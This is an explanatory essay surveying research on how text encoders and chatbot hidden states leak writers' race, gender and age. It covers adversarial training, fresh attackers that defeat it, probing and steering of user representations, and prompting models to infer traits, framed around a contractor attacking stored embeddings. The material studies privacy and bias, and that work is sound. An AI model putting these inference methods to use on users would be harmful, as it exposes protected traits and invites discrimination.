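Real data is seldom balanced, so they also built a version of the sentiment task in which one group had written 80% of the positive tweets and the other group 80% of the negative ones. Race now helped predict sentiment, and the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They trained and tested this attacker on balanced tweets, so it couldn't have reached that accuracy by inferring race from sentiment alone.

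Leakage is not always this strong. In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) considered an attacker who intercepts the vector that a user's phone computes from a text and sends to a server, which uses it to predict a rating or a topic. They trained LSTMs to predict the ratings in Trustpilot reviews from five countries. The best attacker predicted gender at most 1.2 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. For age, the improvement over guessing ranged from 0.2 points in the United States to 10.5 in France. With blog posts, where the task was to predict the topic, the attacker identified the writer's gender 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

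In another version, they added the reviewer's age group and gender as two extra words at the start of each review, because these details can make ratings easier to predict. The attacker's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 81.3% on gender in the American reviews, and from 63.4% to 75.3% on age in the Danish ones.

### Where the race labels came from

Twitter doesn't record its users' race, so Elazar and Goldberg took their labels from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett et al. had collected 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in its census block group, an area of some 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets to get a first estimate for that user.

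Then they fitted a model with four lists of word probabilities, one for each group. In the model, users draw words from the four lists in roughly the proportions of the groups in their neighbourhood, but each tweet can depart from those proportions. Words that are much more common in mostly Black neighbourhoods end up with high probabilities on the African American list, and each tweet gets a score for how much of it seems to come from that list. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can get a low score if it contains none of these words. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a score above 80% for one group.

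The model had picked up African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation that linguists had long described. Blodgett and colleagues found the dialect's "habitual be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often in tweets their model linked to African Americans as in those it linked to white users. They also checked 31 spellings that earlier studies had tied to the dialect, such as "sumn" for "something". All but one were more probable on the model's African American word list.

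They called the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for a user's demographics and noted that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. Across users, the share of words from the African American list correlated at about 0.8 with the Black share of the neighbourhood. That figure partly reflects a setting they chose, which controls how closely the model ties words to places.

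An attacker that predicts "race" in these experiments is therefore predicting whether a model of words and neighbourhoods assigned a tweet to African American English. The label depends partly on the tweet's own wording, so the wording is bound to predict it, and Elazar and Goldberg describe their data as an extreme case for this reason. Nobody asked the users their race, and a Black lawyer who tweets in standard English would probably count as white in this data or not appear in it, so the 83.9% is not an estimate of how often an attacker could identify someone's race.

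Dialect can still lead to unequal treatment. Blodgett and colleagues ran a popular language-detection program on the tweets in their dataset, and it classified 13.2% of those linked to African Americans as not English, compared with 7.6% of those linked to white users. Nearly all of the rejected tweets they checked were in English. A firm that discarded "foreign" messages before measuring customers' opinions would lose a larger share of messages from Black customers than from white customers. Although a vector that encodes dialect is weak evidence about any one person's race, a decision based on it could disadvantage Black people as a group.

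### Gradient reversal

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove the traits by adversarial training. The usual method comes from computer vision. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted an image classifier trained on labelled synthetic pictures to work on unlabelled photographs. They added a second classifier that guessed which source a picture came from, and trained the encoder to make it fail. If the vectors from both sources look the same, what the main classifier learned from the synthetic pictures should also work on the photographs.

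For text, the second classifier, called the adversary, guesses the writer's trait instead. Let L_y be the loss on the task and L_z the adversary's loss on the trait. Training adjusts three sets of weights at once, with opposing aims:

- the task classifier's weights, to make L_y small
- the adversary's weights, to make L_z small
- the encoder's weights, to make L_y − λL_z small, which means doing well on the task while making the adversary do badly.

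The number λ sets how much the encoder gives up on the task to hide the trait. Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how much the loss would change if a weight increased slightly and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For an encoder weight θ, the update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_z/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. Suppose that increasing a particular weight would help the task, with ∂L_y/∂θ = −0.2, but would help the adversary more, with ∂L_z/∂θ = −0.3. With λ = 1 the bracket is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so training lowers the weight and the task suffers a little. With λ = 0.5 it is −0.05, so training raises the weight and the trait becomes a little easier to read.

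Ganin and Lempitsky introduced a simple way to do adversarial training with ordinary software. They put a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's vector to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradients by −λ on their way back to the encoder. The adversary therefore learns normally, while the encoder is updated in the direction that makes the adversary worse. Researchers have since used adversarial training on larger systems, including a model that summarises clinical notes, while others try to erase traits after training.

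In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) used gradient reversal to train a model to predict ratings from Trustpilot reviews, with adversaries for the reviewer's country, sex and age group. When they protected one trait at a time, the adversary's accuracy on country fell from 53.4% to 22.1%, where guessing gives 20%. On sex it fell from 66.9% to 62.9%, close to the 62.3% from always guessing the more common sex. Age was harder to hide, and accuracy fell from 65.3% to 61.1% against a baseline of 57.8%. The model predicted ratings as well as before.

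Li and colleagues judged privacy by the accuracy of the same adversaries that their encoder had learned to defeat. Coavoux and colleagues warned that this could overestimate privacy, so they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker from scratch. They tested three defences on the Trustpilot reviews, including one much like Li and colleagues' method. When no profile words were added to the reviews, none of the defences lowered the attacker's average accuracy on age and gender by more than 2.2 points.

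### A fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg compared the adversary's accuracy during training with the accuracy of a new attacker trained afterward. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race peaked early, then dropped and fluctuated around 50%. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, so by the standard Li and colleagues had used, race had been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. The attacker reached 56.0% on the sentiment task and 63.1% on the mention task. The table gives accuracies in percent, and random guessing would score 50 for every trait.

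| Task | Trait | Trained directly on the trait | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Fresh attacker, adversarial encoder | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race (dialect) | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mention | Race (dialect) | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

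Adversarial training removed some of the race signal. It removed less than a fifth of the above-chance signal for gender and about a fifth for age, and in both cases the model got worse at its task.

An adversary can fail during training even though a new copy of it succeeds afterward, because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary as it is at that moment. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 for tweets in African American English and −1 for the rest. The adversary learns that a positive number means the dialect. The reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to swap the signs, so the adversary is wrong every time until it relearns, and the encoder swaps them again. Over many rounds the adversary is right about half the time, yet at every moment the number fully reveals the dialect. A new attacker trained on the frozen encoder can learn to read the dialect from a few examples.

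Real training is messier than this, and Elazar and Goldberg didn't show that it happened this way in their models. But the logic holds for any encoder. The adversary's accuracy measures how well one classifier did while the encoder was still changing, but an attacker can train a classifier on the finished encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky had written that the second classifier's loss indicates how different two sets of vectors are only if that classifier has learned to separate them as well as possible. They wanted accurate labels for photographs and could measure that directly, so falling short of this mattered less for them than it does in privacy work, where any remaining difference is a failure.

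Among other possible causes, Elazar and Goldberg tested for overfitting, in which adversarial training would fully remove the trait from the representations of the training tweets but not from those of new tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers still predicted the trait with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, depending on the task and trait, so adversarial training hadn't fully removed it even from the training tweets.

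Next they ran the whole sentiment experiment ten times from different random starting points. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on the race for 946 of the test tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. These tweets included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house", which have spellings or grammar typical of the dialect, though not its most obvious markers. Their words were also rarer in the training data than the words of tweets on which the attackers split evenly. This may be because training adjusts a word's vector only when the word comes up, so a rare spelling like "Bestfrand" gets few corrections. The results show that an average accuracy of 56% can hide a group of tweets that the attacker usually gets right. A real attacker couldn't identify these tweets in quite the same way, because it would have vectors from only one encoder.

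Rare words explained only part of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the LSTM layer of a better-protected one, and vice versa. The attacker's accuracy was 59.3% when only the word vectors were leaky and 67.8% when only the LSTM layer was, compared with 64.5% when both were. Most of the signal therefore seemed to come from how the network combined words.

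### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ as high as 5, and used several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights, in the hope that each would detect a different trace of the trait.

For race and sentiment, only five adversaries together did better than a single ordinary one, lowering the fresh attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%. Every larger adversary left slightly more information about race in the vectors than the ordinary one did. The sentiment model never got above 50% accuracy with λ = 5, and it failed to learn its task with ten adversaries. For gender, five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 54.1%. For age, the attacker's lowest accuracy was 53.2%, at λ = 5, but the model's accuracy on its own task fell to 69.0%, from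 74.7% without an adversary.

The results are erratic across settings. An adversary with 500 hidden units cut the attacker's accuracy on age to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 units left it at 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. Much of this is probably chance variation between training runs, and if so, the best of a dozen settings looks better than it is. Finding out which setting worked also requires a separate attacker.

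On the unbalanced tweets, where race helped predict sentiment, the ordinary adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%. Using five adversaries reduced it to 58.6% but lowered sentiment accuracy by eight points. Every other change led to more leakage than the ordinary adversary.

Even if training had removed race from the vectors completely, it would have guaranteed less fairness than the paper suggests. The appendix correctly proves that if race can't be predicted from the vectors and the data is balanced, the model will give positive answers equally often for both groups. It then argues that the model must also have the same error rates for both groups, which doesn't follow. Suppose half of each group's tweets are positive, and a model is right about every tweet by a white user and wrong about every tweet by a Black user. It would still call half of each group's tweets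 positive, so its answers would reveal nothing about race.

### Would the attacker work on other people?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the attackers had learned. They pointed out that a trait can be predictable for different reasons. A phrase like "as a mother" indicates gender almost anywhere. A word like "bling" might go with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews. And in any finite collection of texts, some features will match gender by chance.

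The gender and age attackers may have relied on patterns peculiar to their dataset, so a repeat of the experiment tested them on 10,000 held-out tweets by people who were not in the training set. Both still scored above chance. The gender attacker got 56.8% with the ordinary encoder and 53.7% with the adversarial one, and the age attacker got 67.9% and 53.5%.

These results are less certain than they look. The dataset contains 436 people, so if they all contributed equally, 10,000 tweets would come from only about 25 of them. A few people whose writing resembles that of another gender could change such a result by several points.

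They then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to other collections. On about 50,000 tweets by 100 new users, the gender attacker's accuracy was 50.9% with the ordinary encoder and 52.6% with the adversarial one. On a separate set of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, it was 51.6% and 50.7%, respectively. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts, it stayed between 48.3% and 50.9%. The age attacker was within about one point of chance on every collection except blogs, where its accuracy was 55.1% with the adversarial encoder.

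The attackers failed on new data even when nobody had tried to hide the trait, so adversarial training doesn't explain the failure. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original attackers had learned correlations in one small sample of people, which would not bias a model's decisions about anyone else.

That is a strong objection to treating 58.5% as a general measure of how much gender the encoder captures, but it offers less reassurance to the people whose vectors are stored. Barrett and colleagues tested whether an old attacker transfers to new collections, but didn't train a new attacker on some of the 100 new users and test it on the rest. The contractor in the support-chat case would do exactly that, because its survey answers come from the same firm's users as its targets. If "bling" goes with a certain age among those users, the contractor can exploit the pattern, even though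 it would be useless on film reviews. Purely accidental patterns wouldn't help, because they wouldn't hold for the firm's other users.

Barrett and colleagues didn't retest race, for which the original evidence was better. Elazar and Goldberg had also run the attack on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. They had expected a rise, because the attacker in the first test had to learn from the same vectors that training had tried to remove race from. The features of African American English are also well documented across many settings, so they resemble "as a mother" more than "bling". But the new tweets came from the same corpus, with labels from the same statistical model. Nobody in this exchange tested whether the attacker would work on text from another source, or on people who had stated their own race.

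The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Elazar and Goldberg showed that an adversary's accuracy can drop to chance while the trait remains readable, and a newly trained attacker's success on the same tweets is enough to prove it. Barrett and colleagues accept this. They showed that an attacker's success within one dataset doesn't establish how well it would do on people outside it, and they say their results don't settle whether adversarial training is a good method.

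### Recognising the author

One way to predict gender in a small dataset is to recognise the people in it. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, provide evidence that this was possible. They used "overlearning" to mean that a model trained for a simple goal also learns concepts that aren't part of it. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict the writer's age group using 46,000 tweets by 151 users, taken from the collection that had supplied the gender and age labels. An attacker given the network's vectors then named the right author for 38.5% of the tweets, compared with 6.9% for always naming the most frequent author.

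With so few people, recognising the author is a good way to predict age, so the network arguably had a reason to learn identities. A second experiment is harder to explain that way, because the link between author and score was weak. The attacker used a model trained to predict the scores of Yelp reviews by 137 users and correctly named the author of 33.1% of reviews, compared with 15.9% for always guessing the most frequent author.

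Adversarial training worked badly on the tweets. The attacker's accuracy fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%, while accuracy on the age task dropped from 76.2% to 58.0%. On the Yelp reviews, the attacker's accuracy fell from 33.1% to 27.3%, and task accuracy dropped by one point.

Song and Shmatikov then recovered part of what the training had hidden. Their attacker first trains its own model to identify authors from labelled texts. It then learns a function that turns each protected vector into an approximation of the vector its own model would produce for the same text, and guesses the author from the result. This raised accuracy to 36.6% on the tweets and 31.4% on the reviews. The function can't add information about the author, so the adversarial training must have made some of it harder to extract without removing it.

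They also point out that adversarial training needs examples of the trait it is supposed to hide, a limit that a stronger adversary wouldn't overcome. In an experiment with photographs, they trained a classifier to tell men from women using faces of only one race. An attacker could still sort new faces into four races with about 61 or 62% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for guessing and 62.2% when the classifier was trained on all four races. They didn't repeat the experiment with text, but a firm that trains its encoder to hide gender and age has no particular reason to expect it to hide religion.

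Song and Raghunathan had more success hiding authorship in sentence embeddings. They trained encoders on 40 million sentences from books to predict which sentence follows another. This training pulls the vectors of neighbouring sentences together, and because neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, the encoder learns to group sentences by author without being given the authors' names. This probably explains why authorship was easier to read from these embeddings than from the others they tried. Adding an adversary to the training reduced the success of the authorship attack by about 80%, and the embeddings remained almost as useful on four standard language tasks.

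The difference from Song and Shmatikov's result on tweets may come partly from the task. An encoder can match neighbouring sentences by subject, so it relies less on who wrote them than a model that guesses ages from 151 people's tweets. The attackers also differed. Song and Raghunathan used a linear classifier with at most 50 labelled sentences per author, while Song and Shmatikov used a network with the same design as the adversary and roughly 120 labelled tweets per author. The 80% reduction was measured against the weaker attacker, so it's unclear how much a better-equipped one could still recover.

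## What do large language models encode about the person writing?

The encoders of 2018 turned a text into a rating or a mood, whereas a chatbot writes a reply that can depend on who seems to be asking. A user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the dollar exchange rate may get it in euros, because the model has inferred that the user is French. The chatbot's hidden states can contain evidence of the user's actual trait, which the contractor in the support-chat case wants. They can also contain the model's inference about the trait, which may be wrong, and a probe can detect that inference instead.

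### The user's trait and the model's guess

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a chatbot's replies to measure its guess about the user. They add a request such as "Write a hypothetical but realistic Wikipedia biography infobox for me" to a conversation and sample ten replies. A second language model judges which gender each reply implies. They call the average of these judgements the chatbot's "revealed belief", meaning only that the replies fit one gender better than another.

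Suppose a woman asks a support chatbot about a faulty drill, and the chatbot describes a man when asked to write her biography. A probe trained on users' survey answers should label her a woman, while one trained to predict the chatbot's replies should label her a man. The second probe could predict every reply correctly and still be useless for identifying users' gender.

Call the trait T, the message S and the hidden states R, as before, and let B be the guess that the replies reveal. The model computes its replies from R, so the data-processing inequality applies once more:

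I(T;B) ≤ I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

A language model's hidden states hold at least as much information about the user as the model's guess does, and they can hold more. If a chatbot treated every user as a man, its guess would never vary, so it would hold no information about gender. A probe trained on the hidden states might still detect gender from cues that the chatbot ignores when it replies.

What a probe recovers depends mostly on its labels. Researchers often have no survey answers, so they train the probe on invented users who describe themselves. The probe then learns how the model represents someone who has said "I'm a woman", but the researchers apply it to people who haven't said so.

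### Users who state their traits

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. In 2,500 short messages, an invented user stated a gender, a race and a social class, and also mentioned someone else, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only detected the word "rich" would misclassify this user, so the probe had to learn to distinguish the user's wealth from the neighbor's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti translated a quarter of all their prompts into ten languages so that the probe wouldn't depend on English vocabulary.

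Logistic regressions fitted to the last token's hidden state at every layer performed best at layer 20 of 40 in Magistral and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen. At each model's best layer, the AUROC across the three traits was 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe on OLMo. Scores stayed high when users only implied their gender, for instance with "as a father", and dropped only slightly over five or more further turns.

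Such scores are weak evidence of a privacy risk, because anyone who read the messages would get every answer right. The experiment is useful because it locates a direction in the hidden states for each trait. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could then apply the same probes, without retraining, to messages that don't mention the trait.

In each message of the first test, a user gave one of the 50 most common first names for men or women in United States census records, or one of 50 last names most common among Black or white Americans. The Magistral probe separated men's first names from women's with an AUROC of 0.989, and the two sets of last names with 0.984.

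Across 50 occupations, the gender probe's output tracked the share of women in each, as reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class probe's output tracked hourly wages less closely, with rank correlations of 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

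They also used 59 everyday items, such as trucks, opera and cheesecake, that 398 Americans had rated on scales of gender, race and class for an earlier survey. The comparison covered only pairs of items that the respondents had clearly told apart. GPT-OSS's probes put about 80% of these pairs in the same order as the respondents on gender and race, and 68% on class. On class, the figure for clothes was only 51%, about chance.

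The associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled ten billion tokens of it and had GPT-5 label the gender of people described as doing particular jobs and sports. The share of women in each job correlated with the probe's output at 0.795, and the share in each sport at 0.776. They note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

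A probe whose predictions match workforce statistics is detecting what the model associates with a job. If 90% of nurses are women, a probe that labels every nurse a woman will be correct for 90% of them but wrong for every male nurse. An attacker using it learns little beyond what the job title already suggests.

### When a user contradicts the stereotype

A user's actual trait is easiest to distinguish from the model's guess when the user states which group they belong to but has interests stereotypically associated with another group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built such cases in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They objected that the role-playing model in Chen and colleagues' 2024 conversations conveyed its users' traits mostly through stereotypes, so nobody could tell what the probed model inferred from stereotypes and what it inferred from plain statements.

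The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opened with either a neutral greeting or a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old", then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or friends' jokes about their character. Some conversations mentioned only neutral items, like bread or watching movies. Others mentioned items that social-science research associates with a group, like miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. The researchers trained probes for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the openings alone, with an extra class for "no information".

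When the user had said nothing about race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations by the end, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama's probe, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, across all models and groups. A less direct request could reveal the assumption. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

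The effect was weaker, but did not always disappear, when users stated their trait. With Gemma, when white or non-binary users mentioned items associated with another group, the probe predicted that group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the user's stated group in 24 to 39%. The same happened for any user with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, although its accuracy stayed above 90% for every trait when the later conversation was neutral.

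Before reading the hidden state for these probes, Neplenbroek and colleagues added the words "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation, or the equivalent for another trait. The model was then about to name a group, so the last hidden state probably reflected its guess more strongly than it would have after an ordinary message. The contractor wouldn't have this help, because a firm that stores embeddings of customer complaints has no reason to add such words.

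### What a probe reads in a neutral message

A probe with only two possible answers gives one of them even when the message contains no clue. An informal experiment from 2026 measured how much the output of probes modelled on Chen and colleagues' changed when a single feature of a message was edited, using 48 ordinary requests to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 520 edited copies.

The classifier gave a neutral question a score of 0.94 for "male". Adding "as a dad of three" raised the score to 0.996, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered it to about 0.5, so the classifier was close to undecided even when the writer had said she was a mother. Adding one emoji changed the prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

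The mother's score makes more sense as a weighted sum, before σ turns it into a probability. A neutral question had a total of about 2.75, the father 5.5 and the mother 0. The two phrases therefore moved the total by the same amount in opposite directions, but from a starting point of about 2.75 instead of 0. Subtracting 2.75 from every total would put the father at 0.94 and the mother at 0.06. The contractor would make this correction automatically, because fitting a probe to the hundred survey answers also sets the constant b. Someone who applied a ready-made probe to the firm's users without adjusting b would label most of the women as men.

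The experiment also produced odd results that a shift can't fix. "My husband and I" scored slightly higher for "male" than "my wife and I", at 0.97 against 0.95. These are single phrases and the gap is small, but a probe that worked as its label suggests should have scored "my wife and I" much higher. Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probes for Llama and Gemma also had an odd default, tending to predict "child" after neutral conversations.

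Chatbots also fall back on defaults when they answer in words. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no clue about the writer, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, social status, education, and urban or rural home. The correct response was to abstain. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a value for nearly every question, while GPT-5 abstained almost every time. Most models that guessed favoured men, and they favoured white, well-off, urban and educated writers even more strongly. Model size didn't predict how often a model abstained. Some models that held back on gender and race still guessed education, including Qwen2.5-72B, which did so for over 95% of the questions.

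The experiment shows that many of these models will assign a trait to a person without evidence when prompted to guess. It doesn't show that they guess whenever someone asks about a cruise. If a company stored such guesses in its user profiles, they would look like real information about the users.

### How far the scores fall with real people

The best test material is real conversations whose writers have described themselves. PRISM, for example, contains 8,011 conversations between 21 chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries who also filled in a survey. Participants either chose their own topic or were asked to discuss something controversial or related to their values.

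Choi and colleagues read traits from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states on PRISM with what they call a decoder, which is more flexible than a probe. The decoder is a copy of the chatbot that receives hidden states from another conversation in place of ordinary words, along with a question such as what gender the model believes the user to be. They trained it on tens of thousands of invented prompts, each revealing one trait, such as how often the user exercises. They included only prompts for which the chatbot's replies fitted the trait, so the decoder learned to predict the chatbot's guesses.

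The decoder identified the user's true gender in 61% of the PRISM conversations, compared with 56% for asking the chatbot directly. It matched the guess revealed by the chatbot's replies in 73%, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders did. If both of the decoder's figures come from the same conversations, then in at least 12% of them (73 minus 61) the decoder matched the chatbot's guess and that guess was wrong.

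Even the 61% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Choi and colleagues kept only conversations in which requests for a biography and an obituary revealed the same gender. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder got 47% of users right, while always guessing the more common gender would be right for about half the people in PRISM.

The linear probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained in 2026 on real conversations did little better. With Gemma 3 12B on a second collection, in which most participants opened with one of 560 prewritten prompts, macro F1 generally stayed below 0.3 when the probe had to choose among all the groups. People who start from a prewritten prompt reveal less about themselves than people who choose their own subject.

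One result points the other way. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied probes trained only on role-played conversations to Reddit comments by people who had reported their gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time without retraining. The poster reporting this result doesn't give the number of comments per person or the proportion of men. If the sample was mostly one gender, always guessing that gender could also score well. The poster also doesn't specify whether the comments included those in which people mentioned their gender. If they did, the probes may have relied on those mentions.

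| Text | Source of the label | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented users who state the trait | The message itself | AUROC 0.921 to 0.999 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Users played by a language model | The assigned role | 94 to 98% accuracy | Garg, on the 2024 probes |
| Reddit comments | Self-reported gender | 89.5% accuracy | Chen and colleagues |
| PRISM, gender | Survey | 61% accuracy | Choi and colleagues |
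| PRISM and similar, two equal groups | Survey | Macro F1 of about 0.70 at best | Neplenbroek and colleagues |

The rows use different measures, so they don't form a single scale, but the drop is too large to come from the choice of measure. Real people show their traits less clearly than invented users do. They also depart from the stereotypes that both the invented conversations and the models rely on, so a probe trained on invented users makes mistakes that one trained on survey answers might avoid.

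The Reddit figure suggests that the amount of personal writing matters a great deal. A support chat about a late parcel is closer to the PRISM data, while years of hobby forum posts are closer to the Reddit data.

Probing studies also leave some people out. Chen and colleagues dropped their initial non-binary category because their generated data and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included only two genders, two races and two classes. A contractor using a two-gender probe would mislabel every non-binary user.

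### Whether the guess changes the replies

To find out whether a model uses a trait, researchers change the hidden states and observe the replies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added a multiple of the probe's direction v to the hidden state h at the best layer while the model wrote:

h ← h + αv.

Then they asked the model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As α increased along the race direction, the answers moved from one country to the other. Steering along the gender direction changed the first name the model guessed for the user, and steering along the class direction changed the neighbourhood. They repeated each question 100 times at every strength and chose the questions for their stereotyped answers, so the test shows that the direction can control a reply, but not how much it matters at the strengths that ordinary messages produce.

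Chen and colleagues made similar edits while models answered 120 requests, and report that the edits had the same effect as telling the model about the user. As they gradually shifted the model's representation of the user toward higher social status, the model suggested more expensive items. They found a causal effect in all the models they tested.

A trait can also be readable from a model's hidden states at one layer even when editing those states has little effect on its replies. Choi and colleagues used one decoder that read a single middle layer. When they edited that layer's hidden states until the decoder predicted a different gender, the chatbot's replies changed far less than the prediction did. Edits made with a decoder that read every layer at once did change the replies. An audit that relied on the first decoder would have recorded a successful correction, but users wouldn't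 have noticed a difference.

Neplenbroek and colleagues had mixed results when they used steering as a remedy. Steering the hidden states towards the group the user had named worked well, and by the end of the conversation the models rated that group most likely in more than 77% of cases. For users who had named no group, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when asked for advice or a story.

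A model can also act on cues without outside intervention. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the user's sport to GPT-5's instructions, as if the chatbot remembered it from an earlier conversation, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. GPT-5 picked the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it declined more than 98% of the time.

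They take this as evidence that the model infers gender and acts on it, but GPT-5's hidden states aren't public, and the experiment can't separate the effect of gender from that of the sport. A model might recommend different work to a dancer and a boxer without representing either one's gender, though the user would still get stereotyped advice.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users revealed their identity on purpose or through incidental cues.

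In real conversations, answers differ little between groups of users. The 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to real chat histories. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, while two individual histories could produce recommendations $20,000 apart. In the other domains, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed between the most distant groups. So the large effects come from experiments that isolate a cue or push the model's representations along a direction, whereas in an ordinary chat everything else the user has written also affects the answer.

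### Dialect

Dialect, which gave the strongest signal in the tweet experiments, also affects the decisions of large language models. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed that models that refuse openly racist requests still systematically discriminate by dialect in their decisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this as a precedent for their own finding that a model can decline to discuss a trait and still respond to cues for it.

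Hofmann and colleagues' finding is indirect evidence that chatbots' hidden states carry dialect, which matters to anyone who stores those states. A model computes its decision from its hidden states, so if two messages that differ only in dialect lead to different decisions, the hidden states must differ too, and the difference must persist up to the layer where the decision forms. The finding doesn't show that a linear probe could read the dialect from a single stored vector, or how many labelled users that would take.

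Asking a model to infer a user's traits doesn't establish what it encodes about them. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer users' race from realistic conversations, dialect, names and explicit statements. It mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. A firm that tested its chatbot by asking for users' race might conclude that it could not detect dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that dialect can affect a model's decisions.

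Tonneau and colleagues also found that chat histories affect a model's advice differently from explicit mentions of a group. This is a reason to doubt that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's race probe, trained on users who said they were Black or white, would respond the same way to African American English. Names are strong, familiar markers, so their results on names may not carry over to grammar and spelling.

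A direct test would train probes on hidden states from messages in both dialects, written by people who had described their own background, and test the probes on other writers. It would also need a bag-of-words baseline, because spellings such as "sumn" reveal the dialect without any language model.

### Asking the model to guess

Attackers who have the text don't need the vectors, because they can prompt a model to infer the writer's traits. The prompt contains that instruction, the text, and a request for answers in a fixed format. It needs no labelled examples and can cover age, gender, location and income together. Staab and colleagues introduced this attack in 2023, in the GPT-4 test on Reddit posts mentioned earlier. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the same period, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer people's demographic details from their essays alone.

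Later results depend heavily on the text. *Stop Tracking Me!* reports an accuracy of about 50% for the attack with open models. That average includes traits with many possible values, such as location, which a blind guess would rarely get right. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2025) found students' traits harder to infer from their essays, and English proficiency easier to detect than gender.

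On PRISM, Kimi K2.6 did better than always guessing the most common label on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For English proficiency, it scored 70.4 against a baseline of 58.9. For education, it scored 33.0 against a baseline of 59.7. Neplenbroek and colleagues had switched off the model's reasoning mode to save computing time, so a current model may do better when it reasons through the clues first.

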